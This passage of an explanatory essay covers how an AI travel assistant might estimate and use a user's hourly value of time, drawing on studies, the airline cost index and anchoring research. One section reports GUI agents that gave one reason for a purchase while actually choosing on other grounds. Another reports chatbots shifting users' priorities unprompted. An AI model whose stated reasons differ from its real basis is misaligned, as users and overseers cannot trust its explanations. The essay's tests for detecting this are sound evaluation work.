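The even split between $20 and $60 was the assistant's prior, its belief before it had seen any choices. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) get this prior from a language model by describing the traveler and asking how much that person would pay to save an hour. In a Swiss rail example, the description includes the traveler's income, trip purpose, whether they have luggage and whether they are paying their own fare. The researchers convert the answer into weights on time and cost. If the answer is 30 francs an hour, for example, one more minute counts as much as half a franc. The researchers then use Bayes' rule to adjust the weights as the traveler makes real choices.

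On seven sets of choices, about things such as transport, cars and beer, this made the earliest predictions 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a prior with no information did. By one measure, the model's knowledge was about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people. On most of the sets, a description of the task alone worked almost as well as one that included the user's details, so an assistant may gain little from asking for a user's age and income before its first guess.

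When Arcanjo and colleagues asked the models for a plausible range instead of a single figure, the models gave ranges so narrow that the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before the system could learn properly from choices. Overconfidence slows learning. If the assistant in the taxi example had started with a 99% probability that the user valued an hour at $20, the $45 ride would have raised the probability of $60 from 1% to only about 10%. It would have taken three such rides to reach the roughly 92% that one ride gives from an even start.

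### Letting users correct what the assistant infers

The user usually knows whether they took the taxi because of the luggage. The assistant could ask, "You paid $45 and got home an hour sooner. Did you take the taxi to save time, because of your bags, or for another reason?"

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports two experiments on this kind of correction. In one, 450 people judged moral dilemmas, and in the other, 449 chose movies, with each person making 20 choices. A language model had already identified ten factors that might matter in each subject, such as privacy for the dilemmas and humor for the movies. After each choice, some participants saw three guesses about what they cared about and could confirm or remove each one. Others could adjust each guess on a five-level scale, from wanting to skip something to loving it.

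By itself, limiting the system to these named factors made its predictions 7 to 8 percentage points more accurate than limiting it to ten random combinations of features. For the dilemmas, confirming or removing guesses added another 4.5 points, and the five-level scale added 2.3. For the movies, the scale added 2.6 points, while confirming or removing guesses had no significant effect. Corrections helped most when the system had seen few choices, as is the case when an assistant has a new user.

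People preferred the corrected profiles in every version, including the movie version, where corrections didn't improve the predictions. A user may agree with the statement "You value your time highly" and still choose the cheaper flight. The assistant should therefore test a profile against the user's later bookings, even if the user has approved it.

### Keeping the rate as a setting

The assistant can record what it learns in a setting that the user can read and change: "Personal trips: about $57 an hour, estimated from one taxi ride in March. Work trips: not set. Ask before spending more than $100 extra." The $57 is the average of the two possible rates, weighted by their probabilities after the ride. Because the setting includes the source, the user can see that the estimate rests on one ride and delete it if they remember taking the taxi because of their luggage.

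The setting should also separate what the user said from what the assistant concluded. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the agent stores every reply from the user word for word and can't rewrite it. It keeps its own summary separately and can revise that as it learns more. This reduces the risk that a guess about the user is later mistaken for something the user said.

A rate that a user states during a conversation may not last. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 200 American adults, some of whom talked through a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Those who did gave more priority to personal concerns than those who didn't, although nobody had instructed the models to steer them that way. The shift had faded by the next task. An assistant that permanently saved a rate from such a conversation would keep applying it after the user's priorities had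 moved back. It could instead use the rate for the current trip and ask the user to confirm it on another day.

Users may also want different amounts of say in how the assistant learns. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that reactions to being asked about preferences seemed to vary more between people than between tasks. The researchers then had three people use their system in at least six sessions over three days and showed them the profile it had built of how they liked to be asked. Three people are too few to show what most users want, but a setting for how often the assistant asks would take little work to add.

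### The rate airlines give their flight computers

Airlines have used an explicit rate between time and fuel for decades. A faster flight burns more fuel but saves on costs that rise with every minute in the air, such as crew pay and maintenance. The airline works out a number called the cost index, and the pilots enter it into the flight computer, which uses it to choose the speeds for climb, cruise and descent. Airbus' *getting to grips with the cost index* (1998) defines it as:

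cost index = cost of a minute / cost of a kilogram of fuel

If a minute costs the airline $15 and a kilogram of fuel costs $0.25, the index is 60. The aircraft should speed up as long as saving another minute takes less than 60 kilograms of extra fuel. The index is the breakeven value of a minute, measured in fuel instead of dollars.

According to *Fuel Conservation Strategies*, a Boeing article (Roberson, 2007), the computer ignores the cost of time and minimizes fuel when the index is zero. An assistant that always books the cheapest flight does much the same. At the maximum index of 9,999, the computer ignores the cost of fuel and flies as fast as the aircraft's limits allow. A typical Boeing 757 flight cruises at 77.8% of the speed of sound at an index of zero, 79.4% at 70 and 84.7% at 9,999.

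An explicit rate can still be wrong. Roberson describes an airline that flew two types of Boeing 737 at cost indices of 30 and 45 when the best value for both was 12. Correcting them would have added one to three minutes to a typical 1,000-mile trip. Together with a change for another type of aircraft, this would have saved the airline $4 million to $5 million a year. Because someone had entered the rate as a number, analysts could check it and calculate what the error cost.

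Airbus found that many airlines struggled to set the index properly. Some adjusted it for fuel prices without considering time, and one copied values from other aircraft models. Flight departments had trouble persuading their accountants to work out what an extra minute cost. Travelers, who have no accounting department, can hardly be expected to state an exact hourly rate for their time.

But the rate often doesn't have to be exact. Airbus notes that an error in the index hardly changes the cost of a trip when the index is near its best value. Further away, an error of $5 a minute in the cost of time could raise the trip's cost by between 0.2% and almost 2%. Airbus recommends realistic low, medium and high brackets over elaborate calculations with poor data. An assistant could similarly offer a user three levels, such as $20, $40 and $60 an hour, and ask for more detail only when a choice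 depends on a rate between two of them.

The index also needs regular review. Jeppesen (2026), a flight-planning company, reports that fuel rose from 25.4% to 31.4% of airline operating expenses in a single year. If fuel in the earlier example rose from $0.25 to $0.30 a kilogram, the index should fall from 60 to 50. A user's rate can go out of date in the same way after a pay cut or the birth of a child.

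The cost index reflects the value of time to the airline, not to its passengers. Airbus lists missed connections and passenger dissatisfaction among the extra costs an airline may include, so a passenger's lost hour counts only to the extent that it costs the airline money. A travel company's assistant could show users a clear number for the value of their time and still count only what their delays cost the company.

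### When a suggested figure shapes the answer

Any figure the assistant mentions may influence the user's answer, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed six products to 55 business students. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Although an irrelevant number affected what the students would pay, they ranked the products consistently, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

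Another of their experiments is more like putting a price on a bad layover. They paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise for up to a minute. Some had first considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents to hear it again, and others 50 cents. The first group then asked for an average of 40 cents, and the second for 60 cents.

Ariely and colleagues also argue that people try to make later answers consistent with their first. An assistant that learns from choices could easily mistake this consistency for new evidence. If a user pays $45 for one taxi because of a suggested figure, and $45 for the next because they paid that before, the assistant would count two pieces of evidence and become more than 99% sure of $60. The assistant should have stayed at 92%, because the second choice only repeated the first.

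Later studies suggest that the effect is less general. The economists Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*, repeated the manipulation and found "very weak anchoring effects" for ordinary goods. *The Robustness of the Anchoring Effect in Valuation Tasks* (Brzozowicz, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments with cosmetics, in which only the real price of a similar product changed what people would pay. A random number may therefore do little harm, but "Most travelers pay about $36 to save an hour" resembles a market price, which did have an effect in those experiments.

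To avoid this, the assistant can give the facts and let the user answer before mentioning any hourly figure. In *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023) recommend choosing deliberately whether to show a recommendation before or after the user decides. They expect people who see it first to accept it with little thought, and people who see it after making their own choice to compare the options more carefully. Their proposal draws on earlier psychology, and the paper doesn't test it. For the flight, the assistant would begin with "$120 more, three hours sooner" and give the $40-an-hour breakeven only if the user asked for help.

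### When nobody reads the disclosure

A notice beside every decision soon becomes a burden. If an assistant makes 30 small choices a day and each notice takes ten seconds to read, reading them all takes five minutes, worth $5 to a user who values an hour at $60. Most people would stop reading them and miss the notice about the $120.

People also overlook problems in text they do read. In a pilot for Zheng and colleagues' experiment, only 6 of 21 participants noticed that an answer broke one of the stated requirements, and only one noticed a factual error. In the main study, 143 of 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI. A developer therefore can't conclude that users noticed an assumption just because it was on the screen.

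The assistant can reserve its notices for choices that depend on where the user's rate falls within its plausible range. If the direct flight cost only $15 more, it would suit anyone who values an hour at more than $5, so the assistant would have little to disclose beyond the fare and the arrival time.

An assistant can report small choices in a monthly summary, such as "I chose the slower option 12 times. This saved you $84 and took 3.5 hours longer." The user saved an average of $24 for each extra hour. Someone who values an hour at $60 would see that the assistant had been too frugal, which they might never have noticed from a single taxi ride.

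### When the stated reason is not the real one

A language model can give a sensible reason for a booking that it made on other grounds. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* compared what agents wrote with what they did in 427 runs on copies of shopping and travel sites. Some agents acting for a user who valued tradition wrote that they would look for a family-owned café, then filtered for places rated above four stars and took the first result. Others wrote about the environment and then bought the item with the bigger discount. The models are from 2024 and 2025, but the same mismatch in an assistant would make a notice about the user's hourly rate useless, because the notice wouldn't show how the assistant made its choice.

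Developers can test an assistant's stated reason by changing the facts it depends on. Suppose the assistant says it booked the connecting flight because it values the user's time at $36 an hour. If the extra fare for the direct flight falls from $120 to $90, the breakeven falls to $30 an hour, which is below the user's rate, so the assistant should switch to the direct flight. If it still books the connection, it didn't base the booking on that rate. It should also make the same choice when the website removes a discount badge or lists the flights in a different order.

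A more reliable remedy is to have an ordinary program do the arithmetic. The model could read the fares and times from the website, and the program could multiply the hours by the user's rate and pick the flight. The explanation would then describe the calculation that determined the booking. The model could still misread a fare, but a user or developer could check the fare against the website.

### Keeping the rate from sellers

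Sellers can use a visible rate too. An airline that sees it can charge more for the direct flight, just as the platform in the Prague taxi simulations earned more when it could tailor prices to riders' sensitivities.

The assistant should therefore keep the rate out of its requests to sellers. It can ask for every fare on a route and compare them on the user's own device. When it must reply to an offer, it should reveal as little as it can. "I'll take the direct flight at $120" shows only that the user values an hour at $40 or more, while "My user would pay up to $180" reveals the rate.

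A seller can still learn the user's rate from what the assistant buys. Suppose an airline charges $150 extra for a direct flight that saves three hours on one trip, and $195 extra for the same saving on the next. If the assistant accepts the first price and refuses the second, the airline knows that the user's rate is between $50 and $65 an hour. The assistant can make this harder to learn by comparing several airlines and, where possible, searching without the user's account. Competition also limits how much an airline gains from knowing the rate, because a rival may still offer a direct flight for $120 extra.

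None of these methods works if the seller runs the assistant. In that case, a user might do better to answer yes or no for each trip than to save a rate.

### Choosing a method for each decision

The right method depends on how much a mistake would cost, how easily the user could undo it and how unsure the assistant is of their rate. An assistant could go through these steps:

1. Drop the options that another option beats on every count, and work out the breakeven valuation between the rest.
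2. Compare the breakeven with the plausible range of the user's rate on this trip. If the whole range is on one side, book the better option and show its price and time.
3. If the range includes the breakeven, multiply the chance of a wrong choice by what it would cost the user.
4. If the user can undo the booking, count the effort of undoing it, plus the full loss from the mistakes they would miss.
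5. Ask first if this expected loss is more than the question would cost. Otherwise book, and state the assumption if the amount is large enough to matter.
6. Save what the user chose together with the circumstances, and let them decide whether it should apply to later trips.

Step 4 depends on whether the user reads the notice. After the taxi ride, the assistant is 92% sure of the $60 valuation, and asking a question would cost about 94 cents. It could instead book the direct flight, which the user can change for free for a day. Reading the notice costs about 16 cents, and switching takes five minutes. If the user would catch nine mistakes in ten, the total expected cost of booking is about 80 cents, so the assistant should book. If they would catch only half, it is about $2.80, so the assistant should ask.

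| Decision | What the assistant knows | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi that costs $1.20 more and saves 1.8 minutes | Nothing about the user's rate | Choose, and include it in the monthly summary |
| Direct flight that costs $15 more and saves three hours | The rate is between $20 and $60 | Book direct, and show the fare and arrival time |
| Direct flight that costs $120 more, with no refund | $20 and $60 are equally likely | Ask before booking |
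| Direct flight that costs $120 more, with a free change for a day | 92% sure of $60, and the user reads notices | Book direct, and state the assumption and the deadline |
| Flight to see a dying parent | A rate from ordinary trips | Ask what matters on this trip, and don't apply the rate |

An assistant shouldn't use a saved hourly value of a user's time to choose their flight to a dying parent, however sure it is of that value, because it came from trips on which an hour mattered differently to the user. For the same reason, the assistant shouldn't use that booking to estimate the value of an hour on ordinary trips.
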